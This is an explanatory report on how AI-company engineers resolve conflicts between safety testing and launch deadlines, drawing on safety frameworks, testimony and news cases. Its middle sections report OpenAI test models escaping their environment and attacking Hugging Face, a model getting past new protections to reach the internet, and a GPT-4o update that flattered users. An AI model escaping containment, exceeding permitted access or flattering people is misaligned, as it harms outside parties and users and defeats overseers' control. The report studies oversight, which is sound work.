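# How individual engineers at AI companies resolve conflicts between safety and deadlines

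## What is the conflict, and where does an engineer meet it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models and release new ones every few months. Before a launch, their staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and build safeguards against misuse. This work takes time, and the launch usually has a set date. A deadline conflict arises when an engineer thinks the schedule allows too little time for safety work or sets the launch too early.

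AI companies write most of the rules on how much testing is enough themselves. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Anthropic published the first in 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. A typical framework defines a dangerous level of ability and the protections a model needs once it reaches that level. Frameworks usually also include conditions for halting a launch, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

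An engineer who wants another week can point to a rule, but the rule may do little to settle the disagreement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but such loose wording makes violations hard to identify. Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, Anthropic's most of all.

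### From training to launch

Research engineers train the model over weeks or months, and research leads decide how big the training run will be and when to stop it. If training finishes a week late and the launch date doesn't move, the remaining work, much of which is testing, loses a week.

Some safety decisions now come up during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the good attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. An engineer can therefore face a conflict between safety and a deadline long before customers hear of the model, over whether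 to continue a training run or let colleagues start using the model.

Evaluators test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the ability tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated and run on every covered model. "Deep dives" are slow and include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations. A short schedule mostly threatens the deep dives.

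Anthropic has given a small public example of how a few days can matter to an evaluation. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit. It wrote that the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and that this made the tests better. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it judged the resulting risk to be low.

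Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to the journalist Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The results go to reviewers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and can consider only what the evaluators had time to find. The group can recommend launching, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and under the company's framework they should keep their recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

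At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names then makes the decision. That person may act without the advisory group, which under the company's framework cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) said the board's safety committee could delay a release while safety concerns remain open. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of it afterwards. They must approve the report beforehand only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

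Neither policy gives the evaluators stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test or launch without first getting a manager's agreement. They can instead escalate the concern to someone with more authority inside the company.

After launch, security and product staff watch for misuse and unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, lists employee reports among the ways the company may detect a safety incident. Deadlines do harm at this stage by delaying safeguards. A safeguard that was "needed for launch" gets moved to the following month, when the same engineers already have the next launch to prepare.

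One recent rule for training and testing comes much closer to stop authority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's more capable models during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. A top-priority alert brings in the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI expanded it after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. By the chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its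 abilities.

### Three weeks of tests in five days

Suppose a company plans 15 working days of tests to find out whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Training finishes late, but the launch date stays the same, so the evaluators get only five days.

| Work | Days planned | Days given | What nobody knows at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test of 200 questions | 1 | 1 | |
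| Same test on a version trained not to refuse, with better tools | 4 | 0 | What the model can do once a user gets past its refusals |
| Six biologists attempt a full task with the model's help | 5 | 0 | Whether good answers add up to practical help |
| Attacks on the safeguards, repairs, retest | 4 | 3 | Whether the repairs work |
| Report to the safety group | 1 | 1 | |

The company decided in advance to treat a score of 70% on the automated test as a warning sign. The model answers 124 of the 200 questions correctly, or 62%, so the report lists it as below the threshold. But the model refused 30 questions, and it got 73% of the other 170 right. If it would have done equally well on the 30 it refused, its real score is about 146 out of 200, or 73%, which is above the threshold. If it could have answered all 30 correctly, its score is 77%. The four-day test on a version that does not refuse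 would have shown whether the model reaches 70%, and OpenAI's framework calls for such a version in its own evaluations.

Meanwhile the attackers found two ways around the safeguards. Engineers patched both on the last evening, and nobody had time to attack the patches.

The safety group could ask for a deep dive, but that would take the days the schedule has just removed, so a technical request becomes a request to move the launch. Much then depends on whether those who want to launch must show that the model is safe or those who object must show that it is unsafe. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. With five days left, that burden can easily shift to those who object. A manager can truthfully say that no test has crossed the warning line, and the evaluator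 can only reply by listing the tests that nobody ran.

The manager may still have a case. Perhaps the previous model did well on all five pieces of work and this one is barely stronger. Tests can always go on longer, and a deadline forces people to choose the ones that matter. Anthropic also argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, though it concedes in the same policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company can usually limit a launch instead of delaying all of it, so an objector can ask for much less than a new date. For example, the company could block biology questions for two weeks, or release the model only to a few hundred known customers, while the evaluators finish.

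### Four jobs, four versions of the problem

The evaluator in this example knows exactly what is missing and has no say over the deadline. Evaluators have the best evidence in a deadline conflict, but much of it is about what is still unknown, which is hard to present.

A security engineer worries that the model will be stolen or will escape its test environment. If the engineer wins the argument for stronger protections, the benefit is invisible, while the expense and delay are obvious to everyone. When OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after the July 2026 breach, it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many jobs were still waiting to restart. Before the breach, an engineer asking for the same work would have had only a forecast to justify it.

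Product engineers build the app around the model, including the filters, age checks and usage limits. Their work comes closest to the launch date, and they often learn of a problem when someone asks them to ship without a safeguard and add it later. Unlike others, they can propose practical options such as switching off one feature or launching to fewer users.

Research engineers tend to face the conflict earlier and without a public deadline, when the question is whether a training run should continue that night. The deadline may be a time slot on scarce chips or a competitor's expected release. Research engineers may also want the run to continue because it is their own work.

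They also have access to different information. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees with limited visibility, and even senior managers and directors, may be unable to tell whether their company follows its own framework. To narrow the gap, OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the safety group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, and Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. A product engineer who is uneasy about a launch may still not know that an evaluator at the same company has relevant test results.

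### Leave, speak up or stay

The usual terms for what people do next come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he examined how customers, members and employees respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a person from leaving at the first disappointment. It can strengthen voice, because someone who means to stay has a reason to put things right, but a loyal person may also keep quiet and hope things improve. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics it most needs.

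When a launch is five days away, most of what could change it is what Hirschman calls voice (objecting) rather than exit (leaving). An engineer who resigns will probably be gone before anyone has answered the objection, so the resignation can influence only later launches. A threat to resign works faster, but it is still voice, backed by the possibility of exit.

### When has an objection worked?

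An objection counts as effective in this report only if it leads the company to delay, narrow, stop or roll back a launch, or to add a safeguard. Listening politely or creating a new reporting form is not enough.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early test evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It didn't name anyone who had objected. Engineers may have argued for a pause for months before the breach convinced executives, or the executives may have needed no persuading. The announcement is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether speaking up works.

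To attribute a change of plan to an engineer's objection, we would need a record of the plan before the objection, a record of the objection, and a later change that nothing else explains well. Outsiders seldom have all three. Launches slip for ordinary technical reasons, several people may object at once, and companies have their own motives for presenting a delay as prudence. The role of evaluators is also hard to identify because a bad test result can stop a launch without anyone objecting, though someone still had to insist on running the test and reporting the result without softening it.

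Public testimony overrepresents conflicts that ended badly, so it doesn't show how often managers agree with engineers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's engineers have 100 deadline conflicts in a year. In 60 of them, the manager agrees and moves the date or adds a safeguard. In 30, the engineer gives up. In the other 10, the engineer resigns, and four of those ten go public. A newspaper reader sees only those four conflicts, and would see the same four if managers had agreed in only 5 cases and 85 engineers had given up.

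Public testimony over-represents people who leave angry. Concerns that two colleagues settle over lunch, or that an engineer never raises, leave no public trace. Testimony can establish that something happened, especially when emails or sworn statements support it, and it can show in detail how the pressure worked, but it cannot show how often such conflicts occur. Voluntary staff surveys have much the same weakness, because people with a grievance or a strong interest in safety have more reason to reply.

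Having an independent outsider ask everyone would help, though not completely. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers, but also cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes work by four outside organisations, including METR, to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules that cover discussions with employees.

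## What have AI staff said about launches that overrode safety work?

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to complain that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of the Times article.

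This is the best-supported of the public cases because the emails show what the objectors wrote and how the executives answered before either side knew the outcome. People who recall a warning after a disaster may remember it as clearer than it was. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker. It comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the subject, and who may not have heard of every measure the company took.

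### The break-in that followed

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing on very hard hacking problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own models were the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

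The two employees had complained about OpenAI's monitoring before it failed. OpenAI conceded in its published investigation that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated the model. That also fits the emails, in which the employees doubted that OpenAI was watching its models closely enough to gauge them.

It is much harder to judge whether the attack would still have happened if the executives had listened. That depends on which models the employees had in mind, what monitoring they wanted and how long it would have taken to install. OpenAI traced the attack within about a day of the alert on 19 July, so an alert on 8 July might have let it stop the models before they did the worst of the damage. But an earlier alert might have taken longer to trace, because by 19 July Hugging Face had already announced a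 break-in and whoever followed up the alert had a fair idea of what to look for.

A longer Chinese summary of the Times article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had got past newly installed protections and reached the internet. Staff who reviewed the records found earlier unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed.

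OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises that it must improve faster. He said it had also slowed some of its development. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns.

If the two employees wanted something like the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the break-in, they were asking executives to accept slower, more expensive tests just before a launch. The executives were wrong about the danger, but many managers would have given the same answer.

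### Years of warnings about security

Other OpenAI staff described the emails as part of a pattern. They told the Times that for months employees had raised concerns about monitoring and had asked whether the software the company used to manage everyday security had weaknesses. They said the company ignored these employees or acted too slowly each time. They also said that the president, Greg Brockman, and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

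These employees are anonymous, but outside researchers who gave their names described similar treatment. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI first questioned the firm's methods, and Stuckey wrote disparagingly in a shared chat channel about how far its researchers had gone. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a different flaw in September through the official programme. He told the Times that the report sat until he wrote to Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Both episodes concern bugs rather than launches, so they support the staff's description of how the company received bad news but provide little evidence about deadlines.

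AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) draws on five people who described internal warnings from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their work. Some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

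Disputes like this often don't involve a particular launch that could be postponed. An engineer who wants to restrict access to the code is asking every project to go a little slower from now on, and each team can reasonably ask to finish its current release first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. He was describing how executives reason, and that reasoning would explain why warnings could accumulate for years without anyone formally rejecting them.

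OpenAI disputes this account. It told reporters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled stores, and that the shared store does not contain the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". In August 2026, according to a source in the same article, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work. The move came the month after the break-in and years after the first warnings.

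The argument inside OpenAI has continued. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and called for AI companies to be run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had helped investigate the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

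### Google's Bard, 2023

Complaints about rushed launches began well before models could break into other companies' systems. When ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it a "pathological liar" in internal discussions, and that one had written to colleagues, "please do not launch". They complained mainly that it confidently gave false and sometimes dangerous answers.

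Members of the team that reviewed Google's AI products for risk concluded that Bard was not ready. According to Bloomberg's sources, the head of the team overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, calling it an experiment. The head of the team said the decision had not been hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who settled on a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings to users.

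In both versions, reviewers objected and Google went ahead, but the versions differ on whether the objection achieved anything. The reviewers didn't get the delay they wanted, but they still achieved something real if their findings led the leaders to limit the launch, rather than Google having always meant to start small and call the product an experiment.

Pressure at Google continued after Bard. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, from May 2025, quotes a memo that co-founder Sergey Brin sent to AI staff that February. Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human abilities. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and told staff, "We can't keep building nanny products." Although a memo like this doesn't order anyone to skip a test,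 an engineer who wants to add another filter knows from it that one of the company's founders thinks there are already too many.

A month later Google released Gemini 2.5, then its most powerful model, without a model card, the document in which a company reports a model's limits and safety tests. It published an incomplete card three weeks after the release and added the results on dangerous abilities on 28 April, 34 days after the announcement. Google may have finished its tests before the release and been slow to write them up. But it had said in a blog post that it evaluated its most advanced models for dangerous abilities "prior to their release", and it later removed those words. A Google spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been committed to developing AI responsibly.

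### GPT-4 in India

Most public evidence about launches comes from reporters and their sources, but there is sworn testimony about one episode. In spring 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk v. Altman, in which he claimed that its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission he had helped fund. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom that his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety.

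Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team, which was preparing for artificial general intelligence. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her main example, the release of a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, released the model before it had been evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the internal group that was supposed to review models before release.

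Campbell told the court that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent. She said OpenAI needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" because the technology would grow more powerful.

Her argument applies to many deadline conflicts. Nobody knows for certain which models are harmless until someone has reviewed them, so a company that skips the review whenever it expects good news will also skip it when that expectation is wrong. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face fits this description closely. Still, skipping one review of a fairly harmless model does almost no harm, and a manager who insists on the review looks pedantic. Reviewers also have limited time, and fully reviewing every small regional test leaves them less attention for the launches that matter. A sensible rule might give low-risk releases a much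 shorter review. Someone with authority would still have to decide that a release is low-risk, and Campbell's complaint was that the release went ahead before the board had done its evaluation.

The case is an incomplete example of a deadline conflict because Campbell described a missed review, not an engineer who asked for more time and a manager who refused. Microsoft also released the model, while the board that should have reviewed it was OpenAI's, so even an OpenAI engineer with the authority to stop OpenAI's own launches might not have been able to stop Microsoft.

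She was also testifying for Musk, who owned a competing AI company, xAI. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got two concessions from her, neither about what she said on India. She agreed that building artificial general intelligence probably required a great deal of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

According to TechCrunch, the episode was one of the reasons OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a decision it later reversed. Tasha McCauley, a board member at the time, testified that the directors had lost confidence in the information they received from him. The court also heard that he had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, which would have left the directors unable to ask for more safety work first.

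Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described another disputed review in recorded testimony. She said Altman falsely told her that the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her broader complaint that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

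Altman testified the following week. He rejected Musk's central claim and said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. His testimony answers the charge that he abandoned the mission, but it doesn't address whether particular models went through review. The best evidence on that is the sworn testimony of two former employees. It suggests that a model could launch without ever reaching OpenAI's evaluators, who then could not object however much testing time they were allowed.

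### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed testing for the model's most serious risks into one week to meet the launch date. An anonymous employee told the newspaper that managers had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

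The party is weak evidence, although it became the best-known detail of the story. Companies plan celebrations for dates that later slip, and a party is much easier to cancel than a launch. The single week of testing is stronger evidence, because an evaluator who gets a worrying result on the sixth day has to ask for a postponement before anyone has checked the result.

OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the group that ran the tests, also anonymous, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the schedule was squeezed and said the company was rethinking how it ran the tests.

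The two insiders more or less agree on the facts but draw different conclusions from them. The first judged the process against what the company had promised, and the second against the tests it had planned. Both can be right, because a team can complete every test on its list and still have too little time for work that wasn't on it, such as following up a strange answer, repeating a test with better prompts or asking an outside expert.

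In June 2024, between the release of GPT-4o and the Post's article, nine current and former OpenAI employees complained publicly about a broader problem. They described a culture of recklessness and secrecy at the company, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Unlike the earlier stories, which each concerned a single launch, this one described a change in normal practice. That makes it more important but also harder to check, because "testing time" can mean the period from the first test to the last, the hours staff spend, or the time outside testers get.

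Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company needed less time for testing because it had made its tests more effective and efficient. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had put more staff and computing power into testing and was spending more on outside experts.

A hypothetical testing programme takes 60 working days, with 45 spent on automated tests and handling data and 15 on experts who try to misuse the model. If better software makes the automated part ten times faster, the programme shrinks to 19.5 days. A critic who looked only at the calendar would call that a cut of two-thirds, even though no safety is lost. To get down to a week, the company must also shorten the experts' part. Hiring three teams to work in parallel would reduce that part to five days and the total to 9.5. To go any lower, the company has to drop some of the work or accept that the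 experts will find less. Some work also can't be done in parallel, because experts can't attack a repaired safeguard until someone has repaired it.

Heidecke's explanation could therefore account for most of a reduction from months to weeks. It accounts less well for a reduction to days, unless the company had also dropped some of the slow work or moved it to an earlier stage.

METR, an outside group that tested OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini before their release that April, wrote that it had less time than with earlier models and had worked "in a relatively short time". It could not see the models' internal reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and it concluded that the limits on its work prevented "robust capability assessments". METR said this publicly, so the claim that at least one outside tester got less time does not rest on anonymous sources.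 Efficiency inside OpenAI would not have helped METR much, since it had to run its own tests. METR credited OpenAI with sharing useful information from the company's own evaluations, and OpenAI said it was trying out secure ways to share the models' reasoning.

A related dispute concerned which version of a model OpenAI tests. The company tested earlier versions of o1, a 2024 model, for dangerous abilities and did not repeat the tests on the version it released. Heidecke said that the tested versions were nearly final and that the later changes were too small to make the model much more intelligent. He admitted that OpenAI should have explained this more clearly.

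His reasoning is plausible for the abilities these tests look for. A model that cannot plan a complicated attack one week is unlikely to learn how through a minor adjustment the next. But this assumes that the people making the late changes know they are minor. If testing ends before the model is final, evaluators can run every test and still not know exactly what the company is releasing.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). Here, too, the company's classification of a model determined how much safety work the public could see. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNBC that testing just before release was no longer enough and that companies needed to be vigilant before and during training. If he is right, an extra week before launch helps less than both sides in these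 disputes tend to assume. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument because it involved a research prototype that OpenAI had not released.

### The update that felt slightly off

In the same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. People posted screenshots of the model praising them extravagantly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI acknowledged that the flattery raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, since a person in a crisis may turn to a chatbot that agrees with whatever they say.

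Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against "positive signals" from users who had tried the update, and launched. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote afterwards. It said the testers had been picking up on "a blind spot" in its other evaluations and that it should have paid closer attention.

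More data would not have stopped the user trials from misleading OpenAI. In such a trial, a company gives the new version to some of its users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model will often get better ratings. Suppose 60% of users prefer the new model's answers when it compliments them. A trial with a million users would measure that preference more precisely than a trial with a thousand, and would make managers more confident in a worse model. The few testers could report only an impression, but they were judging whether the model behaved well, which the trial did not measure.

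Managers cannot stop a launch every time someone has a bad feeling about it, because testers who know a model well will find something odd about most new versions, and most of the oddities will not matter. But the company could have treated the remark as a reason to look further. A few people reading several hundred conversations for signs of flattery might have settled the question in a day or two.

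This case shows the burden of proof falling on the people with doubts, although OpenAI didn't mention a deadline in its account and the testers may not have asked for a delay. The managers had numbers in favour of launching, and nobody required them to explain the testers' unease before they went ahead. OpenAI later promised to let judgements like the testers' block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

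OpenAI had the testers' opinion before the launch but released the update anyway, and withdrew it only after the screenshots spread, so the withdrawal doesn't count as a success for the testers. The episode also weakens Heidecke's argument about o1 a little, because it showed that a fairly small revision can change a model's behaviour in ways that the company's standard tests miss. He was speaking about intelligence and reasoning, though, and the flattering update did not make GPT-4o dangerously clever.

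### How good is the evidence?

Every case here except Bard's launch concerns OpenAI. That may partly reflect how the company behaves, but its former executives have also testified under oath in a lawsuit, and its staff have talked to reporters unusually often. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and persistent critic, called OpenAI's security terrible but said other AI companies were not much better, according to 凤凰网. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

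| Case | Documented | Anonymous | Disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | The launch, and Google's description of it as an experiment | The reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready, and the claim that the head of their team overruled them | Who made the decision, and whether the objections led Google to limit the launch |
| GPT-4 in India | Campbell's sworn testimony that the release came before the safety board's evaluation | Nothing essential | Whether anyone objected in time, and whether a deadline played any part |
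| GPT-4o, May 2024 | The launch date, and OpenAI's admission that the launch was stressful | The single week of testing and the remark about the party | Whether a week was enough |
| Shorter testing, April 2025 | Heidecke's confirmation that testing took less time, and METR's statement that it got less time than before | The reduction from months to days | Whether efficiency explains the reduction |
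| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The testers' doubts, the launch, the withdrawal and OpenAI's admission of error | Nothing essential | Whether the testers asked for a delay |
| Security warnings at OpenAI, from before late 2022 | DePue's public criticism, and the researchers' named accounts of how OpenAI handled their reports | Most of the internal warnings and the leaders' reactions | How exposed OpenAI's most sensitive work was |
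| Monitoring warnings at OpenAI, 2026 | The emails that the Times saw, the break-in and OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals | The claim that no new safeguards followed the emails | Whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in |

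## Why do engineers go along with a deadline they think is unsafe?

Engineers who think a launch date is unsafe often keep working towards it, even without threats from their company. A delay has obvious downsides, objecting can hurt the engineer who does it, and there are sometimes good reasons to keep the date.

### The price of two weeks

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*), or about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, launching it two weeks late costs about $63 million. Someone in finance can calculate that before the launch date is discussed, while the engineer has only an estimate of the chance of an accident. If the company waits and no accident happens, nobody can tell whether the extra tests prevented one, so the engineer can't show that the delay was worth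 $63 million.

The company must also pay its bills whether or not the model is ready. AI companies order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centres could total about $1 trillion through 2045. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if he bought $1 trillion of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was explaining why Anthropic buys cautiously, but his example also shows why slower sales can frighten executives even when a company is growing very fast.

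In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing what he saw as more safety work than its competitors. He called the strain of staying in business while keeping the company's values "just incredible". He was answering Patel's question about whether AI tools really make programmers more productive, not talking about a rushed launch. But Amodei had left OpenAI partly because he thought it neglected safety, and he described the same tension between safety and revenue at his own company.

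Shareholders may add to the pressure to meet deadlines. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. It also tells them to look for safety incidents, so shareholders could in principle punish a company for rushing. But they may worry more about delays, because a delay affects the next quarter's results and an accident may never happen.

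### What an objector can lose

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Salaries for many roles start above $200,000. Shares usually vest over four years, which means employees come to own them gradually and forfeit the rest if they leave. Under the standard terms, someone who leaves in the first year gets none. OpenAI has dropped that one-year wait, according to Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, so a new employee there has a little less to lose by objecting.

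Shares also give engineers a financial reason to launch quickly, but a single delay has little effect on the shares' value. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares of a company worth $830 billion, OpenAI's reported valuation in February 2026. If a two-week delay lowers the company's value by the $63 million in lost sales, the engineer loses about $230. Dismissal would cost the engineer all their unvested shares, and even vested shares may be at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

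Demand for AI staff ought to make engineers less afraid of losing a job, because they can often find another and the new employer may replace some of their shares, but blacklisting would keep them from being hired elsewhere. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared blacklisting and 40% feared losing equity. The 82% is a poor guide to deadline conflicts, since the question also covered worries about capability and accuracy, and someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated demonstration would count. The reasons are more believable, and engineers have named money, visas and workplace culture in research interviews too.

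A dismissal can make employees fear retaliation even when nobody can prove that it was retaliatory. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that being unable to prove retaliation in such a case sends a message to everyone still at the company. Three of the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that October warned of a "chilling" effect on employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). Even a colleague who sees only a one in three chance that either dismissal was retaliation will speak more carefully.

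For an engineer on a work visa, losing the job can also mean leaving the country. Holders of the H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, normally have 60 days after a job ends to resolve their immigration status. The Trump administration has proposed ending that grace period and charging employers $103,265 for some H-1B petitions, which would make it harder to find a new employer. Rahman reports that Anthropic had 219 H-1B workers approved between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, not counting workers on other visas.

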